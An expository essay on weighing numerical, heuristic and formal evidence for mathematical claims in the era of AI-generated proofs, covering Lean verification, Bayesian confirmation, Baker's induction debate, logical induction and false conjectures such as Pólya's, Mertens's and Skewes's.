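# How much numerical and heuristic evidence should count in AI-assisted mathematics

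## Proof, conjecture and evidence: the basic terms

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from accepted starting points, called axioms, by steps that each follow logically from earlier ones. A proved statement is a theorem, and other mathematicians may build on it without reservation. A conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians propose or believe but have not proved. Proof is the official standard in mathematics, but mathematicians rely on weaker evidence for much of their daily work, such as choosing which conjecture to attack, guessing whether an approach will succeed, and deciding whether a colleague's long argument deserves a month of reading.

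AI systems have made such judgements far more frequent. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published more than seven hundred mathematical manuscripts from a single internal model. Clason, Helin and colleagues (2026) report in *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* that fewer than half came with a computer-checked proof. Readers have to decide how much to believe the others before anyone has finished checking them.

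### Informal and formal proofs

Euclid's theorem that there is no largest prime number shows what an ordinary proof looks like. (A prime is a whole number above 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself.) For any whole number N from 2 upwards, let M be the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to N, plus 1. Dividing M by any number from 2 to N leaves a remainder of 1, so none of those numbers divides M. But M, like every whole number above 1, has a prime factor, which must therefore be larger than N. So for every N there is a larger prime.

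This proof is complete by textbook standards, but it assumes without proof that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, and it leaves unstated the rule of logic behind each "so". DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, call this an informal proof, one that mixes prose with symbols and leaves many steps to a shared understanding between author and reader. A formal proof is a derivation within a fixed system of rules that spells out every dependency from axioms to conclusion, so that a machine can check it.

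Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, describes the standard view that an informal proof is rigorous if and only if a routine translation would turn it into a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, reject this as an account of what makes proofs valuable. They point out that mathematicians almost never settle a dispute by formalizing the contested argument, and that some badly flawed papers led to whole new fields. But they grant that a correct informal proof generally has a formal counterpart. Their disagreement with the standard view is mostly about what proofs are for, so it matters less when the only question is whether a result is reliable.

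In principle, anyone who doubts an informal proof can ask for more detail until every step just applies a rule. In *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) give the example of Nelson, who announced in 2011 that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict one another. Other mathematicians pointed out a subtle flaw, and Nelson accepted it and withdrew the claim. Klowden and Tao write that the literature contains many mistakes, that papers in some fields run past a hundred pages, and that only the most prominent results are sure to be checked line by line. For other papers, experienced readers rely on what they call "smell", an early impression of whether the author has a clear strategy and knows where the difficulty lies.

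Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs line by line. Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. The user writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in Lean's language, and a small trusted component called the kernel then has to approve the proof (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). New proofs can cite results from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Clason and colleagues describe the effect as a transfer of trust from each separate proof to one checker that all users share and have examined for years.

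Until recently, formal proofs were rare because translating proofs into a formal language took so much work. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic generated a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean, in 11 days.

### The Riemann hypothesis

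The most useful single example of a conjecture with a long trail of evidence is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, this function is the sum of an infinite series:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Leonhard Euler found that multiplying together the factors 1/(1 − 1/p^s), one for every prime p, gives the same value. The two expressions agree because each whole number above 1 factors into primes in exactly one way. The sum over all whole numbers therefore carries information about the primes.

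Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1 and a is the "real part". The function's zeros are the inputs at which its value is 0. They include −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call trivial because they are easy to find. The Riemann hypothesis states that every other zero has real part exactly ½.

These zeros control how irregularly the primes fall. The number of primes up to x is close to the integral of 1/log t from 2 to x. Up to one million, there are 78,498 primes, and the integral gives about 78,627. Riemann's formula for the prime count corrects this smooth estimate with one oscillating term for each nontrivial zero, and the term's size grows roughly like x raised to the zero's real part. If all the real parts are ½, the error stays within a constant multiple of √x · log x. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric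 about the line of real part ½, so if any zero were off the line, at least one would have a real part greater than ½, and the primes would stray further from the estimate. Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with a Lean proof, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified on the Lean community blog in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). We can now compare 167 years of earlier evidence with the answer.

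### Evidence short of proof

The most direct support for a conjecture comes from checking cases. *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice* (Franklin, 2020) takes from the mathematician George Pólya the rule that a conjecture becomes more probable when one of its consequences turns out to be true. For example, "All odd numbers have odd squares" implies that the square of 131 is odd, and it is (17,161). The probability rises more if the consequence was surprising beforehand. The verified range is the finite set of cases that someone has checked. For a conjecture about all whole numbers, such as Goldbach's (every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes), the verified range always leaves infinitely many cases open.

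A heuristic argument gives a reason why a statement should be true, but some of its steps are only plausible. Many heuristics about primes use a random model, which treats the primes as if they were chosen at random, subject to known constraints. For example, every prime except 2 and 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. With no known reason to favor any of these endings, we expect all four to be equally common in the long run, and in this case a theorem confirms it.

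Mathematicians also argue by analogy, from a statement they can prove in one setting to its counterpart in another. André Weil proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for certain other zeta functions, and some specialists counted this among the best reasons to believe the original hypothesis. The weight it deserved depended on how close the two settings are, and Franklin notes that the experts did not all agree about that.

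Expert opinion is another kind of evidence. No one can follow the proof of every result they use, so mathematicians believe many theorems because respected specialists do. The Simons Foundation calls this limit a "trust bottleneck" in *From Trust to Verification*. Mathematicians also rely on specialists to assess conjectures. A supervisor who picks a problem for a doctoral student commits three years of the student's time based on a judgement that the problem is tractable. Such opinion is partly second-hand evidence, because the expert has usually seen the same computations and heuristics as everyone else. Anyone who counts both the computations and the expert's full confidence is counting some of the evidence twice.

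### Putting numbers on confidence

The Bayes factor measures how strongly evidence favours a statement. It is the probability of the evidence if the statement is true, divided by its probability if the statement is false. To use it, one starts with a prior, the probability one gave the statement before seeing the evidence, and converts it to odds.

Suppose a mathematician gives a conjecture a prior probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. A computation then produces a result that has probability 0.9 if the conjecture is true and 0.1 if it is false. The Bayes factor is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Multiplying the prior odds by 9 gives odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9. If the prior were 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, the same evidence would raise the probability only to 0.5. A Bayes factor of 1 leaves the probability unchanged. This happens when the evidence would have looked the same whether or not the conjecture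 was true, for example when any counterexample would have to lie far beyond the numbers that the computer tried.

Franklin argues that the probability of a mathematical statement describes how much the known evidence supports it, even though the statement is already true or false and no chance is involved. He holds that this support is real whether or not a proof also exists. Before the Greeks developed deductive geometry, people could measure many triangles with three equal sides, find three equal angles each time, and reasonably expect the same of the next one, and this was still good reasoning after the result was proved.

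Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. If a person or an AI system gives a probability of 0.9 to each of a hundred conjectures, about ninety should turn out to be true; if only seventy do, the forecaster is overconfident. A single outcome is almost no evidence about calibration. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell true claims from false ones, by giving every new claim the base rate, which is the share of comparable claims that turned out correct.

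### A true statement can have a wrong proof

Confidence in a statement is different from confidence in an argument for it. DeDeo and Duede illustrate this with a faulty version of Euclid's proof. It assumes that N is the largest prime, forms the same number M, shows that no number from 2 to N divides M, and concludes directly that M is prime. That inference is invalid. If N = 5, the product is 120 and M is 121, which no number from 2 to 5 divides, but 121 is 11 × 11. The theorem is still true, and the proof can be repaired by using a prime factor of M instead of M itself.

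Professionals make mistakes of this sort too. Weatherall and Wolfson repeat an old joke that Solomon Lefschetz, a founder of modern topology, "never stated a false theorem nor gave a correct proof." In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. The hard case was a country with five neighbours. Kempe made two exchanges of colour among the surrounding countries to free a colour for the one in the middle, but *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* recounts how P. J. Heawood showed in 1890 that making both exchanges at once can fail. Heawood's objection invalidated Kempe's proof but was not a counterexample to the theorem. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with a computer check of almost two thousand configurations, and their proof builds on Kempe's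 attempt, according to MacTutor's *Image of Alfred Kempe*.

A reader can be much more confident in a statement than in its proof, but should never be less confident, because a correct proof guarantees its conclusion. Suppose a reader thinks a new proof has a 60% chance of being correct, and would still give the statement an 80% chance on other grounds if the proof were wrong. The reader's confidence in the statement should then be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. In practice, confidence in a statement tends to raise confidence in its proof. Klowden and Tao observe that mathematicians often accept plausible arguments with minimal checking and meet surprising ones with heavy scepticism, even when the surprising ones are right.

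The distinction still applies when a theorem has a formal proof. A Lean proof of Euclid's theorem shows that the theorem is true, but it does not make the faulty version above sound. Similarly, if an AI system produces a paper with a formal proof of its main theorem, the theorem is established, but the paper's argument may still contain an error unless the formal proof follows the same steps.

### Four forms of AI-written mathematics

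AI systems present mathematical results as bare answers, proof sketches, informal proofs or formal proofs, and the reader has to check something different in each case.

A bare answer, such as a number, a formula or a "yes", leaves everything unchecked, though a reader can sometimes test it numerically. The Ramanujan Challenge of 2026, for example, posed ten problems about formulas for constants such as π (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, 2026). Anyone with a computer could compare the two sides of each formula, but agreement to many digits is numerical evidence, and the task was to find proofs. A correct answer is also weak evidence of correct reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues that found a gap of about 16 percentage points between how often models'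 answers were correct and how often their reasoning was. In the 2026 paper's own tests, the gap was smaller for the best and largest models.

A proof sketch gives the steps of a proof but leaves some of them unproved or unchecked. A reader can judge whether the steps would yield the theorem if they all held, but one of the gaps may contain the whole difficulty. Code can also be a sketch. In Lean, an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or declare a fact as a new axiom, and the file will still compile. When submissions assumed known theorems in this way, Sorani and colleagues graded them as partial.

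An informal proof is presented as complete, but it remains unchecked until competent people have read it. A reader's impression of whether a proof is right is less reliable when an AI wrote it than when a person did. Klowden and Tao warned in March 2026 that AI-written mathematics can look flawless and still contain an elementary blunder, such as the assertion that all odd numbers are prime. Reading proofs is also slow, and the Ramanujan Challenge alone drew 228 submissions with 4,802 pages of proofs in prose.

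In a formal proof, the kernel has checked the steps, but a reader still has to check that the statement is the intended one. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false. Lean will accept the statement as well formed, and would also accept a proof that it is false. Only a reader who knows Fermat's theorem will notice that the proof disproves a different statement.

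## Whether examples can confirm a general statement

Computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to about 4 × 10¹⁸ and found no exception, but the conjecture covers infinitely many cases. Paseau's *Non-deductive Justification in Mathematics* uses the conjecture as a case study in believing mathematical statements without proof. Some philosophers have denied that such a check is evidence at all. Those who accept it still have to explain how strong it is, and the usual theory of probability is poorly suited to measuring this.

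### Pólya's patterns

Pólya's rule that a conjecture gains from each verified consequence follows from Bayes' theorem. Suppose a conjecture A implies a statement B, and B turns out to be true. Because A would have made B certain, the new probability of A is

P(A | B) = P(A) / P(B)

P(B) is at most 1, so dividing by it never lowers the probability of A, and raises it whenever B was in doubt. If P(A) was 0.1 and P(B) was 0.2, the probability of A rises to 0.5. If P(B) was 0.9 instead, the probability of A rises only to about 0.11, so confirming a surprising consequence gives A more support.

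Pólya added that a new consequence counts for more when it is unlike the ones already verified. The formula also explains this, because once B is known, verifying another consequence C divides the probability of A by P(C | B), which is already near 1 if C closely resembles B. Many similar checks therefore add much less than the same number of separate pieces of evidence. Anyone who has seen Goldbach's conjecture hold up to 10¹⁸ expects it to hold for the next even number, so one more success adds almost nothing.

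Franklin treats these patterns as principles of logic. On this "objective Bayesian" view, a body of evidence supports a conclusion to a fixed degree, whatever anyone thinks, so a jury can be right or wrong about whether the evidence in a trial meets the required standard. The degree need not be an exact number. Subjective Bayesians ask only that a person's probabilities obey the axioms, so they leave the starting values open. Both camps accept Pólya's patterns and agree that evidence can never raise a prior of exactly 0, since 0 divided by P(B) is still 0.

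### What a million successes are worth

Suppose a conjecture covers N cases and we have checked that the first n hold. To calculate the probability that the rest hold, we need an assumption about how the checked cases relate to the others. The simplest is that the cases are exchangeable, meaning their order makes no difference. We can then model each case as succeeding at some unknown rate r, like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. A uniform prior treats every value of r between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

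For a given r, the probability of n successes in a row is rⁿ. Averaged over all values of r, this is 1/(n+1). The probability that all N cases succeed is likewise 1/(N+1). Dividing the second number by the first gives

P(all N hold | the first n hold) = (n+1)/(N+1)

After a million successes, the next case has a probability of 0.999999. The probability that the next million cases all hold is only about 0.5, and for all cases up to a trillion it is about one in a million. The probability that all cases up to N hold tends to 0 as N grows without limit. So on these assumptions the examples make the next case almost certain but do not raise the probability of the general statement. This is because a uniform prior gives probability 0 to r being exactly 1, and no number of examples can raise a probability of 0.

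The obvious repair is to give the general statement a prior p of its own. If it is false, which has probability 1 − p, we assume as before that the cases succeed at an unknown rate with a uniform prior. A true statement passes n checks with certainty, and a false one passes with probability 1/(n+1). The Bayes factor is therefore n + 1, and the posterior probability is

p / (p + (1−p)/(n+1))

With p = 0.1 and a million successes, this comes to about 0.99999.

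That figure is far too high because the calculation rests on unrealistic assumptions about false conjectures. Under a uniform prior, half of them would fail in more than half of all cases. The calculation also treats order as irrelevant, so exceptions would be as common among the first cases as anywhere else. Almost any false conjecture would then fail quickly, and only one in a million would survive a million checks. But nobody proposes a conjecture that fails half the time. The false conjectures that mathematicians take seriously have already survived the easy cases, and their exceptions may be rare or start late. One that Pólya proposed, about numbers of prime factors, first fails at 906,150,257. Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption when someone draws cases at random from a finite set, as probabilistic tests for prime numbers do, but checking 1, 2, 3 and so on is not random sampling.

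We can drop the assumption by writing q for the probability that a false conjecture of this kind would pass the check. The posterior is then p/(p + (1−p)q). For p = 0.1, it depends on q as follows.

| Chance q that a false conjecture would pass | Probability of the conjecture after it passes |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.99999 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.10 |

The same million successes could correspond to any row, because the length of the verified range does not determine q. Estimating q requires some knowledge of the conjecture, such as where its exceptions would probably lie if it had any.

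Larger Bayes factors have the same weakness. Franklin reports that Gronau and Wagenmakers tested whether the ten digits appear equally often in the decimal expansion of π, and found that the first 100 million digits favour equal frequencies over unequal ones by a factor of 1.86 × 10³⁰. This factor depends on how one spreads probability over the alternatives. If the digits were evenly spread for the first trillion places and uneven only after that, the first 100 million would look just as even, so they are no evidence against that possibility.

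### Baker's argument from small numbers

In *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?* (2007), the philosopher Alan Baker argued that checked examples give no support to a statement about every whole number. He called a number "minute" if a person could write it down in ordinary decimal notation, with exponents allowed but not exponents of exponents. By this standard even 10⁸⁰⁰⁰ is minute. Every number anyone will ever check is minute, but infinitely many numbers are larger. Because a number's size also affects its properties, Baker considered any sample biased, as well as a vanishingly small part of the whole.

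The premise about size comes from the logician Gottlob Frege, who wrote in 1884 that position in the number series matters, unlike position in space. For example, no number between 200 and 300 has more than eight prime factors (counting repeats), while 10¹⁰ has twenty. Primes and squares also become scarcer as numbers grow.

Baker still thought that mathematicians had good reason to believe Goldbach's conjecture, but because the number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes tends to grow with the number. There are 2 ways for 10, 6 for 100 and 28 for 1,000. An exception would be an even number with no such sums, which seems much more likely among small numbers than large ones. This is a good argument that q is low for Goldbach's conjecture in particular. But if we know about the growth only from computed cases, the claim that it continues is itself a generalization from examples,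 so a consistent sceptic would need an independent argument for it.

### Replies to Baker

Walsh and Waxman replied that scientific samples are biased in a similar way. Everything scientists observe is close to us in space and time, yet we still trust their generalizations. Baker, in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*, answered that we know a number's size affects its properties, but have no similar reason to think that a physical object's closeness to us affects its properties.

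Franklin grants that the bias weakens the evidence but argues that some of its force remains. Someone who has seen only white swans in Europe has some reason to expect white swans elsewhere, though less than if the sample had come from every continent. Franklin also points out that the bias does not affect modest predictions, such as the prediction that the next number will behave like the earlier ones. This fits the calculation with the uniform prior, where the next case was nearly certain to hold even though the general statement had probability 0.

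Baker credits Paseau with distinguishing several doubts that are all called "size scepticism". One is that small numbers are peculiar. Another is that larger numbers are always better evidence than smaller ones. Baker's 2007 argument relied on a third, that a sample from a single range of sizes is unrepresentative.

Paseau has tested these doubts against the rules of probability. The probability of a general statement is the product of the probabilities that each case holds, given that all the earlier ones do. If the product is to stay above 0, these individual probabilities must approach 1. If the general statement has a probability of 0.5, for example, at most 68 of them can be 0.99 or lower, because 0.99⁶⁹ is already below 0.5. So the risk of a first exception cannot keep rising with size, and larger cases are not always the better test. But the calculation does not show which cases are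 risky. They could all be too large for any computer to check, so the worry about an unrepresentative sample remains.

For some conjectures a theorem removes this worry. In the 1930s Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. That left only finitely many smaller cases to settle, and Harald Helfgott completed the proof in 2013.

In 2024 Baker withdrew the sceptical conclusion. Baker still holds that the sample is biased, but now argues that the bias makes the evidence stronger. Suppose someone tests a claimed limit to human strength on a thousand professional athletes. The athletes are unrepresentative of humanity, but they are the people most likely to exceed the limit. If none of them does, the claim is better supported than it would be by the same result from a thousand people chosen at random.

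In Baker's view, the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are like the athletes. They include many primes, squares and other special numbers, whereas beyond 250,000 there are runs of a thousand consecutive numbers without a single square. They include most of the extreme cases, where general claims often break down. For example, 2, the only even prime, is an exception to Goldbach's conjecture unless the statement excludes it. They also include rare combinations, such as 144, the only number above 1 that is both a square and a Fibonacci number (a term in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, …, where each term is the sum of the two before it).

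Baker admits exceptions. Only three perfect numbers (numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors) lie below 1,000, so checking up to 1,000 barely tests the conjecture that all perfect numbers are even. The first number that is a sum of two cubes in three different ways is 87,539,319, because larger numbers have more cubes below them to combine. A handful of cases is also too few. The claim that every odd number is prime or a square holds up to 13 but fails at 15.

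Baker's new argument is, in effect, that most false conjectures fail early, so q is low. This is plausible for a statement written down before looking at any numbers. But mathematicians usually find conjectures by looking at small numbers, and they repair a statement when they find a small counterexample, as the exclusion of 2 from Goldbach's conjecture shows. Cases that helped to shape a statement do not independently test it. Baker also points out that mathematicians nearly always start with the smallest cases and rarely sample larger ones at random. This is weak support because, as Baker acknowledges, small cases are also the easiest to compute. This leaves the fairly modest claim that passing the first thousand cases can make it reasonable to look for a proof.

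### The problem of logical omniscience

All the calculations so far break a rule of ordinary probability, which is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then that fact is a theorem, and a theorem follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be equally certain of the digit, even without having computed it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues give this example in *Logical Induction* (2016) and trace the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Philosophers call the requirement logical omniscience, because it gives every theorem probability 1 from the start.

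This undermines Pólya's patterns. It is a theorem that 1,000 is a sum of two primes, so the statement has probability 1 before anyone looks for the primes. Dividing the conjecture's probability by 1 leaves it unchanged. A logically omniscient reasoner would therefore learn nothing from any computation.

Franklin holds that examples support a statement whether or not a proof also exists, which explains why it makes sense to talk about evidence for a necessary truth. But the mathematical problem remains, because Franklin keeps the usual axioms, under which a conclusion has probability 1 whenever the evidence implies it. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed relaxing this rule so that it would apply only once someone had proved the implication. His proposal does not specify which probabilities to use before the proof, when a mathematician most needs them.

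### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replaced the demand for perfect consistency with a condition on betting. An older argument for the axioms of probability is that anyone who violates them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. This standard is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem you don't can take your money. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore considered only opponents with limited computing power.

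"Logical Induction" describes an imaginary market that opens once a day. Every mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the statement. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of established results. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell, and its running time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

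A trader's shares have a possible value for each assignment of true and false that is consistent, by simple logic, with the results on the list so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded over all time but its possible gains are not. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit its prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this roughly as the condition that no polynomial-time strategy with finite risk tolerance can make unbounded profits.

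Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever and a trader bought one share a day. The trader would risk 50 cents a day until the prover proved the statement, and every share bought after that would bring a certain profit of 50 cents. The total risk is finite and the profit is unlimited, so this market fails the test.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can pass this test. The algorithm works through a list of all the permitted traders, gives each one a budget, and merges them into one trader, with less weight on those further down the list. Each day it searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist because the rules require trades to change continuously as prices change. Without that rule, a trader could buy the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below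 50 cents, sell it otherwise, and profit at any price.

The theory gives a precise sense in which examples support further examples. A program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though no single proof covers all inputs and each run takes far longer than the last. Running it on any particular input proves that the output for that input is 0, 1 or 2. A logical inductor's price on day n for the statement about input n approaches $1 as n grows, even if that run will not finish for centuries. If the price kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and repeat. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. Where there is no pattern to find, the inductor's prices approach the frequency instead. If late digits of π are as unpredictable as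 they seem, the probability it gives to each one being a 7 approaches 10%.

By contrast, if the axioms neither prove nor refute the general statement that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, the statement's price settles strictly between $0 and $1. Its probability is therefore not zero, as it was under the uniform prior, but it never becomes certain, however many individual cases the prover confirms. In 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed that a good reasoner's belief in a general statement should approach certainty as the examples seen approach all examples. No computable method can do this and also have beliefs that are logically consistent in the long run.

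Logical induction offers very little practical guidance because its guarantees concern only the long run. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if someone changes its prices on finitely many days, for example by resetting them to zero on day 23. The criterion therefore places no limit on the probability a reasoner may give to Goldbach's conjecture today.

No program can compute how long to wait for a theorem's price to stay close to $1, either. Suppose one could calculate, for any statement and any price level below $1, a day after which the price would stay above that level if the statement were a theorem. We could then find out whether any statement is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the price fails to stay above one of these levels after the calculated day. The check would eventually rule out every statement that is not a theorem, because the price of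 such a statement settles below $1. But no program can decide in general which statements of arithmetic are theorems, so no program can calculate these days.

The algorithm is also extremely slow, and it cannot be directed at a particular question. Garrabrant and colleagues say logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". They begin their paper by asking how much Yitang Zhang's theorem on the gaps between primes, published in 2014, should raise our confidence that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Their theory does not supply a number, and two logical inductors could give quite different answers on any given day.

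## Conjectures that passed long computer checks and were false

Past failures of well-tested conjectures show when q, the chance that a false conjecture would pass a given check, is close to 1. The best-known cases are Pólya's conjecture about prime factors, Mertens's conjecture about a related running total, and the belief that a standard estimate always exceeds the count of primes. All three failed for the same reason, which also explains why checking more cases was a weak test.

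### Three claims about primes

In 1919 Pólya conjectured that, up to any limit from 2 onwards, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Up to 10, for example, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 have an odd number of prime factors, while 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10 have an even number (1 has none, and zero is even).

C. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that Pólya's conjecture has a counterexample, according to Nipissing University's *Computers vs. Proof* (2017), and estimates at the time put it above 10³⁰⁰. The first explicit counterexample, found in 1960, was much smaller, at 906,180,359. Tanaka later showed that the smallest is 906,150,257, and an ordinary computer can now search that far in minutes. Nobody has proved that the majority switches infinitely often between numbers with an odd number of prime factors and numbers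 with an even number, as *On variants of Pólya's conjecture* (2026) notes.

In 1897, Mertens conjectured that the sum M(x) = μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(x) always lies between −√x and √x for x above 1. The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if the square of a prime divides n. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Hurst (2016), in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, computed M(x) for every x up to 10¹⁶ and found no exception.

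Apart from a few values of x below 33, the total M(x) stays within 0.571√x over that whole range, well inside the conjectured limit of √x. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (Johnston and Trudgian, 2025) takes this bound from these computations. Among whole numbers above 1, the total comes closest to the limit at x = 5, where M(x) is −2 and √5 is about 2.24. The hardest test in the range therefore came almost at once, as Baker's argument about small numbers would lead us to expect. The conjecture passed that test, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985.

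The third claim is about π(x), the number of primes up to x, and the logarithmic integral li(x), which differs by a constant of about 1.05 from the smooth estimate in the Riemann hypothesis. According to *New bounds for the prime counting function π(x)* (2014), Carl Friedrich Gauss found that li(x) was larger than π(x) for every x up to 3,000,000 and conjectured that it always is. *On the first sign change of θ(x) − x* (2014) reports that later computations extended the verified range to 1.39 × 10¹⁷.

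J. E. Littlewood had already proved in 1914 that π(x) overtakes li(x) infinitely often, but his proof gave no idea where. In 1933 Stanley Skewes showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that the first crossing comes before about 10^(10^(10^34)), and in 1955 he gave a larger bound without that assumption. R. Sherman Lehman brought the bound down to 1.65 × 10¹¹⁶⁵ in 1966. *The Skewes number for twin primes* (2011) reports that π(x) exceeds li(x) at more than 10⁵⁰⁰ consecutive whole numbers just below that point.

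Carter Bays and Richard Hudson then used a million pairs of zeta zeros to find a crossing near 1.398 × 10³¹⁶. In *Prime Number Races*, Granville and Martin call the reasons for thinking this is the first crossing compelling, but no one has ruled out an earlier one. No one has confirmed by counting primes that π(x) is larger at any specific x, either.

### A sum of waves

Alamadhi, Planat and Solé (2011), in *Chebyshev's bias and generalized Riemann hypothesis*, give a convenient approximate formula for the gap between the estimate and the count:

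li(x) − π(x) ≈ (√x / log x) · [1 + 2 Σ sin(γ log x)/γ]

The sum has one term for each nontrivial zero ½ + iγ of the zeta function with γ > 0. The factor in front sets the overall size of the gap, and the expression in square brackets determines its sign.

The 1 in the brackets comes from the squares of primes. Riemann's method gives li(x) as an estimate of π(x) + ½π(√x) + ⅓π(∛x) and so on, rather than of π(x) alone. The term ½π(√x) is about √x/log x, so li(x) exceeds π(x) by about that amount on average, which is why π(x) starts out smaller than li(x).

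Each zero then adds a wave. The first zero, with γ ≈ 14.13, gives a wave of height 2/14.13, or about 0.14. This wave repeats each time log x rises by 2π/14.13 ≈ 0.44, which means x has grown by a factor of about 1.56. The next zero, with γ ≈ 21.02, gives a wave of height 0.095 that repeats whenever x grows by a factor of 1.35. Higher zeros give smaller and faster waves. Each wave repeats at regular intervals of log x, so its cycles, measured in x, get longer as x grows.

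For π(x) to overtake li(x), the waves must add up to less than −1. The largest can contribute only −0.14. Even if the first twenty all reached their lowest points together, they would contribute only −0.98, so at least twenty-one are needed. At a typical x the waves mostly cancel. But the heights 2/γ add up to infinity over all the zeros, so there is no limit on how low the sum can go if enough waves line up. Littlewood proved that enough of them do line up infinitely often, in both directions.

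The formula also shows how the numerical evidence misled people. Granville and Martin list how much the estimate exceeds the count at powers of ten. The last column below divides each excess by √x/log x, which gives roughly the value of the expression in brackets.

| x | Excess of the estimate over π(x) | Excess divided by √x/log x |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 3,103 | 0.71 |
| 10¹³ | 108,970 | 1.03 |
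| 10¹⁶ | 3,214,631 | 1.18 |
| 10¹⁹ | 99,877,774 | 1.38 |
| 10²² | 1,932,355,207 | 0.98 |

Almost all of the growth in the excess comes from the factor in front. The excess grows more than 600,000-fold, which makes li(x) seem to be pulling away, but the quantity that has to reach zero moves up and down around 1 and is no further from zero at 10²² than at 10¹³.

The formulas for Pólya's and Mertens's totals are similar, but their waves have different heights and starting points. Pólya's total is the count of numbers with an even number of prime factors minus the count with an odd number. Its formula also has a term that equals about −0.68 after dividing by √x, so the odd count is usually larger. Mertens's formula has no such term, so its waves alone must reach 1 or −1 on the same scale to disprove his conjecture.

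### How rare the failures are

Rubinstein and Sarnak (1994), in *Chebyshev's Bias*, calculated that π(x) is greater than li(x) with a logarithmic density of about 0.00000026. Logarithmic density is the share of the log x scale on which this happens, so the stretch from 10 to 100 counts as much as the stretch from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰¹. This measure suits waves that repeat in log x, whereas the ordinary proportion of whole numbers for which π(x) is greater than li(x) has no limit.

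A rough calculation treats each wave as if it were at a random point in its cycle. A wave of height a then has variance a²/2. Adding the variances for all the zeros gives about 0.046, so the sum of the waves has a standard deviation of about 0.215, and −1 is 4.65 standard deviations below the mean. A normal distribution would fall that low about 1.6 times in a million. The true figure is about a sixth of that, because a sum of waves with fixed maximum heights reaches extremes less often than a normal distribution does.

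Rubinstein and Sarnak needed two assumptions to make this exact. The first was the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions, the related functions that describe primes with a given remainder. The second was linear independence, which means that a sum of finitely many of the values γ, each multiplied by an integer, is never exactly 0 unless all the integers are 0. If linear independence holds, the positions of the waves behave in the long run like independent random ones.

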